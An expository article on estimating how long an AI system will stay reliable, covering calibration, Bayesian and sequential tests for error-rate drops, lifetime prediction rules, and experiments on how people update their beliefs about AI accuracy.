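# How well people can judge how long an AI system will stay reliable

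## What is being estimated and how an estimate is judged

People who depend on an AI system have some view of how often it makes mistakes and how long that error rate will last. The view may be explicit, as when a hospital sets a date for re-testing a diagnostic model, or implicit, as when nobody checks the outputs any more. Either way, it is an estimate that can be right or wrong.

Suppose a customer-support team rents a language model from an outside provider to answer questions about refunds. For two months the team has checked 50 answers a week by hand, 400 in all, and found 12 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Checking takes half a working day each week, so the team would like to stop for a while and needs to decide when to check again.

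The answer depends partly on costs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) examines a closely related decision, when to replace an ageing model with a freshly trained one. It finds the best schedule from the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. The support team can work out the cost of a check and of a wrong refund, but it has to estimate future performance.

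An estimate of how long a system will stay reliable is easy to confuse with two other judgments. The first is whether a single output is correct, such as the model's answer of yes when a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The second is how reliable the system is now. *Reliability* here means the probability that a system's next output on a stated kind of task is correct, and the team's best estimate for refund questions is 97%.

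Skill at one of these does not carry over to the rest. The figure of 97% does not pick out the wrong answers, and an employee who spots every wrong answer on sight may have no idea what the model will be like in spring. Nor does good performance today fix how long it lasts. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated thousands of deployments of four standard types of predictive model on 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather. They kept only models that predicted well at the start and only data without abrupt changes, and quality still fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairings. On one dataset a neural network worked accurately for a year and then began to degrade, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. At deployment both would have looked fine. (These were small models trained once on a year of data, so the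 91% should not be read as a forecast for a rented language model.)

The third question arises only because a system can be *non-stationary*, meaning that its error rate changes over time, so its past error rate may differ from its current one. If the support model's error rate always stayed at 3%, one good measurement would answer the question. But the rate may change if customers start asking about new topics or the provider issues an *update*, which is any change to the model, its instructions or its serving software that can alter outputs.

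Engineers often use "reliability" to cover both a system's error rate and how long that rate lasts. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". This definition suits a pump, but a language model that errs three times in a hundred even when it is working well immediately fails to meet it. It is more useful to ask about the error rate and its duration separately, since a person can be right about the rate and badly wrong about how long it will last.

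### Time to degradation

*Time to degradation* is the time until a system's error rate first crosses a stated limit. The phrase has no definite value until someone names a task, a limit and a clock. Suppose the support team could see the model's true error rate each month (in practice it sees only samples), and suppose the rates ran like this:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
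| Refund questions | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Delivery questions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For refund questions, the model lasts four months with a limit of 5% and seven months with a limit of 10%. For delivery questions, we know only that it lasts more than eight months.

*LAVA* (2024) describes a deployed model that predicts how long virtual machines in a data centre will keep running. Its accuracy stayed stable for several months after deployment, but it needed retraining about once a month to keep that accuracy high. The model's lifetime could therefore be given as several months or about one month, depending on how much loss of accuracy the operator will accept.

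The clock can count calendar time, uses or model versions. Suppose the support model handles 500 refund questions a month and crosses the 5% limit when the provider switches to a new version at the start of month 5. The crossing then comes after four months, after 2,000 answers, or at the first version change. These counts may not line up the same way for another team. With ten times the traffic, a team that checked every 2,000 answers would check about every twelve days. If updates cause the trouble, versions are the natural unit, but a customer can count them only if the provider announces them. Counting uses tracks the harm better, because wrong answers accumulate as more answers are sent. Vela and colleagues instead use a model's "age", the time since it was last trained on then-current data.

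The word "first" in the definition also matters, because error rates can recover. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports on detectors of malicious software trained on data from July and early August. By October they caught only 60 to 75% of the malware in some weeks, while detectors trained on September data caught more than 95%. In the last week of November even old detectors were back above 80%. Some researchers therefore ignore brief declines. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026), which studies models during training, counts a model as degraded when the gap between its accuracy on two datasets exceeds five percentage points and stays above that for at least 81 of the next 90 training steps. A similar rule requiring two consecutive months above 5% would move the support model's date from month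 5 to month 7. Using the first crossing is more cautious and suits a team that is accountable for every bad month, but lifetimes measured under the two rules are not directly comparable.

Reliability statisticians use two kinds of data, and *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) applies both to AI. Time-to-event data show when each unit failed, or how long it has survived so far. Degradation data are repeated measurements of performance. Once a performance limit is stated, crossing it counts as an event. The support team has eight weekly measurements of one system, which has survived two months without an event.

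Time to degradation is easy to confuse with several other quantities that are also described as "how long". One is how long a fact stays true. *ViAdminShift* (2026) builds a test from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which made a set of correct answers wrong on a known date with no change to any model. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) has language models predict how long a given fact will stay true. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". They also label 1,121 of the questions non-stationary, meaning that the pace of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes more often during the Games than between them. Outdated facts do raise an AI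 system's error rate if its task is to report current facts. But how long an answer stays true is a property of the world, and a system can also degrade on arithmetic, where answers don't expire.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, publishes time horizons for AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon is given in hours, but it measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do and not how long the model will stay reliable. A model with a four-hour horizon may keep it for years or lose it in the next update. METR (2026) also warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI can work independently. Forecasts of how the horizon will grow are about future models.

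An agent's decline within a single long task is closer to the ordinary meaning of wearing out. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell as the number of steps rose, and that a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Success follows a geometric curve if every step has the same chance of a fatal error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. The step count restarts with each new task, whereas degradation of the system itself persists over time.

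### Calibration and resolution

Suppose a company runs ten AI tools and asks three employees how likely each tool is to stay within its error limit for the next three months. Eight of the ten tools do.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Tools that stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% for all ten | 8 of 10 |
| Ben | 100% for five, 60% for five | 5 of 5, and 3 of 5 |
| Chloe | 60% for eight, 40% for two | 8 of 8, and 0 of 2 |

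*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the things given 80%, about 80% happen. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which tool to check first, because she gave the same one for every tool. They lack *resolution*, the degree to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Ben is calibrated too and has some resolution, since both failures fell in the group he was less sure of. Chloe separated the tools perfectly, but her probabilities were wrong, because everything she gave 60% came true. Her fault is easier to correct than Ana's, because a manager who knows Chloe's record can read her 60% as a yes, while Ana's forecasts give no information about how the tools differ.

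Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* (2022) that calibration cannot identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the measured calibration error as small as they like. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) adds that a forecaster can do this with a randomised strategy, without knowing what process generates the outcomes. The strategy adjusts each new forecast using only the record of its past forecasts and results. Foster and Hart would test forecasters by the Brier score, a penalty for the distance between probability and outcome, which measures both calibration and the quality of the sorting. They also show how to correct any forecaster's calibration while keeping the sorting, which is roughly what Chloe's manager does by eye.

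Calibration measured over a long period can also hide a change in the model's reliability. Suppose a user gives every answer from a model a 90% chance of being right. The model is right 97% of the time for six months, and 83% of the time for the six months after an update. With equal use in both halves, the user is perfectly calibrated over the year, even though the estimate was 7 percentage points too low before the update and 7 points too high after it.

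Ten cases are far too few to measure any of this well. Even a forecaster whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will see exactly eight successes in ten only about 30% of the time. Small samples are a much bigger problem for judgements about durations than for judgements about single outputs. A researcher can collect and mark a hundred judgements of the form "is this answer correct?" in an afternoon, but a hundred judgements about the next three months require many systems and a three-month wait. Systems that share a provider may also all fail with the same update, which leaves fewer than a hundred independent cases.

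### Belief, trust and reliance

The beliefs about reliability discussed above can be stated as numbers and compared with the facts. Much of the experimental literature instead measures trust or reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), following the human-factors researchers Lee and See, treats *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is an action, such as accepting the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

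People can also rely less on the source they find more credible. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human teachers as more credible than AI but turned to them less, because teachers were harder to reach and asking them had social downsides. Reliance is therefore weak evidence of belief. A support worker who sends out every answer unread may think the model is right 99% of the time. She may also think it is right 70% of the time and that she would do no better, or she may just want to finish work sooner.

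Trust ratings have the opposite weakness. They measure the person's own judgment, but in units that do not match an error rate. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers and found that the most common test compares the trust ratings of people who used a more reliable system with those of people who used a less reliable one. If the more reliable system gets higher ratings, people noticed the difference, but the test cannot show whether both groups overrated their system.

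Most experiments that measure beliefs about reliability concern whether the next recommendation is right and whether the participant will accept it. Raees and Papangelis describe reliance research as the study of how well people tell good advice from bad, case by case. Time plays a small part in this research. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, note that much of the work measures trust at a single moment, and that most studies which follow trust over time use systems whose reliability never changes. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies. The measures they describe include questionnaires, compliance, response times and, occasionally, brain recordings. Some studies also have participants rate how predictable the system seems, but that rating is not an estimate of when the system will stop being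 reliable.

A search of preprints found no experiment in which people predict how long an AI system will stay reliable and researchers later score the predictions against what happened. The search did not cover psychology and human-factors journals, so such an experiment may exist. In one of the closest results, *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation*, an algorithm rather than a person uses the last 100 steps of a model's training to predict whether lasting degradation will begin within the next 200. Piryani and colleagues asked six graduate students to judge how soon the answers to 240 questions would change, and a language model's labels matched theirs 76% of the time. But the students were judging facts rather than AI systems, and the study compared their judgments with the language model's labels, not with the dates on which the answers changed.

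## What a record of past outputs can show in theory

The fair standard for people judging an AI system is what an ideal statistician could infer from the same record, which is not very much. A few dozen checked answers are consistent with a wide range of error rates, and a few months without trouble rule out almost nothing about how soon a problem will occur.

### A constant error rate

Suppose the support team tests its model on a new kind of question, warranty claims, and finds that 45 of 50 answers are right. Assume for now that the model's reliability is fixed and that its answers are independent, like tosses of one biased coin.

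A Bayesian judge starts with a *prior*, a distribution for what she believed before seeing the data, and then updates it. For right-or-wrong data, the convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters. Beta(1, 1) treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each right answer adds 1 to the first parameter and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second, so the 50 checks turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(46, 6). Its mean, 46/52 or 88.5%, is the probability that the next answer is right. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 79% to 96%. The model's reliability has about a 40% chance of being above 90% and about a 20% chance of being below 85%.

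The range narrows slowly as the team checks more answers. For the refund questions, where the team found 12 errors in 400 answers, the same method gives an error rate between 1.7% and 5.2%. Because the top of that range is above 5%, two months of checking do not quite rule out that the model has already passed a 5% limit.

Many published tests of language models instead use the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a textbook shortcut that gives 82% to 98% for the warranty questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of such tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the shortcut's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the beta method or a corrected formula, the Wilson interval.

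The shortcut fails worst when every answer is right, because its interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. The *rule of three* handles that case better. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 50 answers without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, and after 300 it could still be 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when someone reports a complication rate of zero. The rule also shows that strict requirements can take impractically long to test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, quotes a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Demonstrating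 that by trouble-free operation alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

The rule of three ignores what the judge knew beforehand, which matters a great deal after a clean record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent for X-ray examinations that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. But a judge might already expect the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and be 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. With that prior, the same 167 patients give an upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

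A team whose provider replaces a familiar model with a new version is in much the same position as the radiologists. The old version's record is useful if the two versions are alike, but results from the 167 patients cannot show whether they are. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long inferred the reliability of new mechanical equipment from that of older equipment, and that this inference is harder to make for software.

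An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best guess. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues used their best estimate of the rate and got 5.3%, so the upper limit made the danger look about a third as large. Someone who overstates how often an AI system raises false alarms, in order to be cautious, will likewise take its alarms too lightly.

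All these calculations assume that the checked answers resemble the ones to come. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of reliability, which is the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, given a stated mix of tasks. For the warranty questions, the chance that the next ten answers are all right is about 32%. The mix matters because it can change the error rate even when the model stays the same. If a model errs on 2% of simple questions and 12% of complicated ones, its error rate is 3% when a tenth of the questions are complicated and 7% when half of them are.

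Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. In a long conversation or an agent's task, an early mistake can cause later ones, so 50 checked answers from five conversations may carry far less information than 50 from separate customers.

### Detecting a drop

The error rate may also change. Suppose the team knows from long experience that the model gets 90% of warranty questions right, and fears that an update has cut this to 85%. The number of checks it needs depends on the risk it will accept of a false alarm (commonly 5%) and of missing a real drop (commonly 20%).

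If reliability is still 90%, the share of right answers in n checks varies around 0.90 with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/n), which is 0.300/√n. To keep false alarms to 5%, the team should set its alarm line 1.645 standard errors below 0.90. If reliability has fallen to 85%, the share varies around 0.85 with a standard error of 0.357/√n. To catch the drop 80% of the time, the alarm line must lie 0.842 of these standard errors above 0.85. One line can do both jobs when

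0.90 − 1.645 × 0.300/√n = 0.85 + 0.842 × 0.357/√n.

This gives √n = 0.794/0.05 = 15.88, so the team needs 253 checks and should raise the alarm if fewer than about 87% are right. If the team also wants to detect an improvement, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the number of checks rises to 316. At 50 checks a week, the team would need five or six weeks to detect a 50% increase in wrong answers.

Those figures are also optimistic. If the team estimates the 90% from a sample rather than from long experience, it needs 540 to 690 checks of each version. Detecting a drop to 87.5% instead of 85% takes about 950 checks, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. For refund questions, distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 3% one takes about 540 checks, or nearly eleven weeks.

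The fixed-size test also requires the team to know when the change might have happened. If reliability falls halfway through the 253 checks, the earlier results raise the average and hide the drop. A *sequential test* avoids this by updating a running score after every check. In one version, CUSUM (cumulative sum), the score rises with each wrong answer and falls with each right one, but never goes below zero. To detect a drop from 90% to 85%, it works well to add about 7 points for each wrong answer and subtract 1 for each right one. While the model is 90% reliable, the score loses 0.2 points per check on average, so it keeps returning to zero. Once reliability falls to 85%, the score gains 0.2 points per check on average and climbs until it reaches the alarm level.

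The choice of alarm level trades delay against false alarms. These are approximate averages for a score that starts at zero:

| Alarm level | Checks until a false alarm, if nothing changes | Checks until an alarm after a drop to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 350 | 87 |
| 40 points | 800 | 130 |
| 60 points | 3,300 | 224 |

At 50 checks a week, the lowest level gives a false alarm about every seven weeks and detects a real drop in under two weeks. The highest gives a false alarm about every 15 months but takes more than four weeks to detect the drop. No setting gives both rare false alarms and quick detection, and a person who watches the answers without keeping a tally can't avoid this trade-off either.

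The problem gets worse if the judge keeps counting old evidence. Beta updating gives every check equal weight, which is right only while the rate stays constant. After 400 checks at 90% and 50 more at 85%, the pooled rate is still 89.4%. The team could use only the last 50 checks, but the interval would again be about 17 percentage points wide.

### How long a system will last

A test for a drop does not predict when one will come. To estimate that, statisticians use the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a change or failure occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard is a constant h per month, the chance of lasting t months is (1 − h)ᵗ. With a hazard of 10% a month, a system has a 53% chance of lasting six months. A system that has already lasted a year has the same 53% chance of lasting six more months, because a constant hazard does not depend on age. Hazards can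 also change with age, rising in things that wear out and falling where engineers find and repair early faults.

The support team has 400 checked refund answers but only two months of survival. Two months without a crossing are still consistent with a hazard as high as 78% a month, the solution to (1 − h)² = 0.05. (The approximation 3/n would give 150%, which is why Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to n above 30.) The team knows the model's error rate to within a couple of percentage points but very little about how long that rate will last. Doubling the number of weekly checks would make the error rate more precise, but it wouldn't help the team estimate how long the rate will last, which requires more months or more systems.

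A clean record is even weaker evidence about something that nobody has tried yet. Suppose the provider issues an update in one month out of six, on average, and 30% of updates push the error rate over the team's limit. The hazard from updates is then 5% a month. Measurements across many services can show how often updates arrive. But if no update arrived during the team's two months, its record contains no evidence about how often updates push the error rate over the limit, however many answers the team checked. Even after four harmless updates in a row, the upper limit on the chance that the next one does damage would be 53%, at 95% confidence.

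When nobody knows the hazard, people may use age as a guide. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, did this at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. According to Carlton Caves's first critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

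Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reasons that if an observer arrives at no special moment in a thing's existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its total life. Its future will then be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. More generally, the chance that its future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). For the two-month-old support model, the rule gives a 50% chance of at least two more months, a 40% chance of at least three more, and a 95% interval from a day and a half to six and a half years.

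Gott tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. Once 312 of the cases were decided, the 95% interval had been right in 295 of them, or 94.6%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the interval is so wide, with an upper end about 1,500 times its lower end.

The main objection comes from Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*. The rule is correct for a mixed group of things met at random points in their lives, but a prediction about one of them uses its known age. Knowing the age, the judge should take the distribution of lifetimes for that kind of thing, strike out those shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. The result matches Gott's rule only for one special prior, in which the probability of a total lifetime T falls as 1/T². That prior has no typical lifetime built into it. (The same rule follows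 from a constant hazard if the judge starts out treating every value of the hazard as equally likely.)

To make the point, Caves offered Gott a bet on six dogs, the ones over ten years old among 24 belonging to members of his university department. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves bet $1,000 a dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not. Gott declined, and none of the six lived that long. He replied that the rule applies to a random dog and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. That is a fair defence of the rule as a statement about groups, but it means giving up the use that made the rule interesting, which was making predictions about particular cases, because anyone asking about a particular dog usually knows whether it is old.

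Gott agrees that real data on lifetimes, where they exist, give better estimates than the rule. For Bill Clinton, 127 days into his presidency, the rule gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. The constitution and the records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796, and Clinton left after 2,795. Gott also advises against using the rule at weddings, because guests come specifically to see the marriage begin. The same exception applies just after a new version of an AI system arrives, when users most want an estimate. Later, a provider's release schedule or announced retirement date supplies a time scale, which Caves would use instead of the rule.

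### Predicting a lifespan from an age

People do seem able to use typical lifetimes when they know them. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict, for example, how long an 18-year-old man will live, how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will take in total, and how long a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years will reign. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, and the amount so far varied from student to student. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then collected real data on most of the topics, worked out the best prediction for each question, and compared it with the students' median answer.

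The best way to predict depends on the shape of the distribution. Human lifespans cluster around a mean, so a good guess is about 75 for anyone young or middle-aged and a little above the present age for anyone old. Film takings don't cluster this way, and the best guess is about 1.5 times the takings so far. For pharaohs' reigns, the best guess is the reign so far plus a fixed number of years. The students' median predictions followed all three patterns. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish these medians from the ideal predictions for lifespans, film takings, film running times, the length of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives. They dropped the questions about marriages because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last forever.

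The students were right to add a fixed number of years to the time a pharaoh had already reigned, but they added too many because they overestimated how long reigns typically lasted. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other undergraduates for the typical length of a reign, the median answer was 30 years, about twice the figure implied by the historical data. Someone who believed this should predict a total reign of about 23 years for a pharaoh in his eleventh year, but the best prediction from the real distribution is about 17.

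The word "optimal" calls for caution for two reasons. First, the study compared medians, and Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) replied by asking whether individuals are accurate or only the crowd is. Second, the ideal predictions rest on a formula that Caves rejects because it does not account for the fact that a random visitor is more likely to land in a long reign than a short one. His correction raises the ideal answer for the pharaoh eleven years into his reign from about 17 years to about 21, so the students' error on that question may be smaller than it looks. The correction would not change the finding that the students believed a typical reign lasted 30 years.

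Students have met many old people and seen many films end, but a user of a new AI version has probably seen very few versions go from launch to failure. Providers often withdraw a version before it crosses any limit, so nobody learns how long it would have lasted. The user may also not know how version lifespans are distributed. If updates arrive at random, the risk is roughly constant, but if the provider replaces the model every spring, nearly all the risk falls in one month. She can borrow a typical lifespan from older software, as the students may have borrowed theirs from modern monarchs. If the borrowed figure is twice the real one, she will check too late, even if she reasons from it perfectly.

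## Experiments in which the AI's accuracy stays the same

Experiments with a constant error rate test the easiest version of the task, because participants only have to keep count of right and wrong answers. People who can't learn a constant rate are unlikely to be able to track a changing one.

### How far people move after each answer

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks: checking whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day trip, and answering a question about a photograph. The assistant was scripted to be right on 3 of the 10 sentences, 6 of the 10 trips and 9 of the 10 photographs, with the errors in random positions. Each participant did all three tasks, for 7,200 trials in total. On each trial the participant chose whether to answer or let the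 AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one.

Before each task and after every trial, participants also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. This is an estimate of reliability rather than a rating of trust, so researchers can compare it directly with the AI's scripted accuracy.

To judge how well participants updated their beliefs about the AI's accuracy, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each participant held their starting belief. They asked participants how they would estimate the AI's accuracy if its next answer was right, and how they would estimate it if the answer was wrong. Suppose a participant first estimates the accuracy at 70%, and says she would go up to 73% after a right answer and down to 64% after a wrong one. A Bayesian would give these answers if her starting belief had the weight of ten earlier trials, seven of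 them successes. One more success would make 8 out of 11 (73%), and one more failure would make 7 out of 11 (64%). Given this weight, Bayes' rule determines how much she should change her estimate after each later answer.

Participants changed their opinions of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The ratio of actual to required change was 0.52 when the researchers used only participants whose answers to the "what if" questions passed strict checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules. The strict checks removed more than half of the updates. Participants could fail them by saying, for example, that an error would raise their opinion of the AI. The benchmark was built on participants' own predictions, so the result means they moved about half as far as they had implied they would.

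Slow updating is only part of the problem. On the grammar task, where the AI is right 3 times in 10, the participant who starts at 70% would overestimate it even if she followed Bayes' rule exactly. Her starting belief counts as much as 7 successes in ten trials, so after ten real trials she would be at 10 successes in 20, or 50%, which is 20 points too high. If she moved only half as far, she would end at 60%, twice the true figure.

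People's starting estimates therefore matter a lot, and they depend partly on temperament. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher. People who knew more about AI also started higher, but by less.

Experience with one task also affected people's starting estimates on the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. When the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate. Because the order of the tasks was random, optimists giving high numbers for everything can't explain that result.

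Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. The participants were using what looked like a single assistant, and someone who doesn't know how an assistant works can reasonably suppose that one that is good with photographs is more likely to be good with grammar. That assumption was false in this experiment. Carry-over is still a practical risk for a team like the one with the customer-support model. After months of good answers about deliveries, the team may start with too high an estimate of the model's accuracy on warranty claims, and its first few dozen checks may not lower that estimate enough.

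People let the AI answer more often when they rated its accuracy higher, and less often when they rated their own confidence higher.

### Estimates that did not move

If people adjust their estimates by half the right amount on average, they could be adjusting by half the right amount every time, or by the full amount on some trials and not at all on others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish these possibilities. Participants left their stated estimate unchanged after 67.3% of trials, and changed it by less than five points or not at all after 76.4%.

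The ratio of actual to Bayesian updating depended heavily on which reports the researchers counted. It was 0.494 over all reports, 0.682 without the ten-trial runs best described by a model of no change, and 0.949 over only the reports that changed. A ratio of 1 would match Bayes' rule, but the 0.949 figure alone isn't enough to conclude that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all.

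The data don't support that conclusion, because the researchers selected reports based on the result. Suppose the AI makes two errors in a row, and Bayes' rule calls for a drop of 6 points after each. Dan doesn't notice the first error and lowers his estimate by 6 points after the second. Eva notices both and privately lowers her estimate by 3 points each time, but she doesn't move the slider until it is at least 6 points off, so she also reports no change and then a drop of 6. Keeping only the reports that moved raises both people's ratios from 0.5 to 1, which hides that Eva privately updated by only half as much as Bayes' rule calls for each time.

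Biswas and colleagues make the same reservation, and say the 0.949 describes the reports rather than measuring learning. The distinction matters for improving estimates, because Eva might give better ones if someone asked her more carefully or rewarded her for precision, but Dan first has to notice the errors.

Some participants kept the same estimate for all 30 trials of a task, although it was off by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Participants who changed their estimate at least once were off by an average of 30.5 points at the start and 21.1 at the end.

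Even the people who updated did much worse than they would have by counting the results. An error of 21 points is large for such a simple task. Someone who began with no opinion, counted the ten results and applied the beta method would have finished about 4 points off on average. That figure is lower than it should be because the script put exactly the right share of errors in each set of ten trials. With answers drawn at random, the same person would have been about 9 points off.

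Participants were more likely to change their estimate when a result was far from what they expected. They changed it after about 37% of the first three trials of a task and about 30% of later ones. Knowledge of AI, confidence and enjoyment of hard thinking did not explain which participants left their estimates unchanged.

The researchers also compared 18 rules that might describe each ten-trial run, including one in which people react differently to successes and failures. "No change" fitted best most often, in 233 of 656 runs. But the researchers also tested this method on artificial runs generated from known rules. They recovered the right rule only 60% of the time for "no change" and as little as 4% of the time for some others, so ten trials are too few to tell what kind of learner a person is.

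### Learning without being told the answer

In that experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether the AI's answer was right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In the first three experiments, all with university students, participants got about half right, which is no better than guessing. Participants then had five short text conversations with an advisor, each about one of the questions. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for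 a particular answer.

Over the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Correct answers shown? | Switched after a record of 4 out of 4 | After 2 out of 4 | After 0 out of 4 |
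|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The overall level of switching varied with the question. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, so changing their mind was easy. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

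With feedback, people followed a language model with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could be chance. Experiment 3 is much stronger evidence that feedback caused the difference than a comparison of Experiments 1 and 2, because it assigned feedback at random, while Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different students.

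In the last conversation of Experiment 3, the advisor was always wrong, and the participant had started out right, with an average confidence of 95%. The 67% figure is therefore not a success for feedback, because it is the share of people who had correctly learned that their advisor had a perfect record and then let it talk them out of a correct answer. Feedback protected people whose advisor had a bad record, but for those with a good advisor, accurately knowing its record made its first error more persuasive.

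In Experiment 3, participants without feedback showed some skill at judging single answers but little at judging how often the model was wrong. In the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was right and 48% if it was wrong. They could often resist a false claim about something they felt sure of. But these false claims didn't make them more skeptical of the model afterwards. In the fifth conversation, the model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as the one that had always been right.

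None of these percentages is an estimate of reliability, since a participant can switch to the advisor's answer out of a high opinion of the advisor or a low opinion of her own judgment. Suppose a participant in Experiment 3 has seen the advisor get four out of four right. If she began with no opinion of it, the beta method gives it an 83% chance of being right next time, or odds of 5 to 1. She is 95% confident in her own answer, which is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1. If she takes both numbers at face value and treats them as independent, her own answer is still favoured by nearly 4 to 1, and she should keep it. But she has also learned from the feedback that two of the four answers she was confident about were wrong. If she concludes that her confidence is no guide to whether she is right, she should switch.

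A good argument can also lead people to switch to the advisor's answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message with that answer instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% of them switched after a perfect record and 6% after a record of nothing but errors, compared with 67% and 21% of those who had a conversation. Both groups saw identical records, so the difference between 67% and 25% must come from something other than what people knew about the advisor's accuracy.

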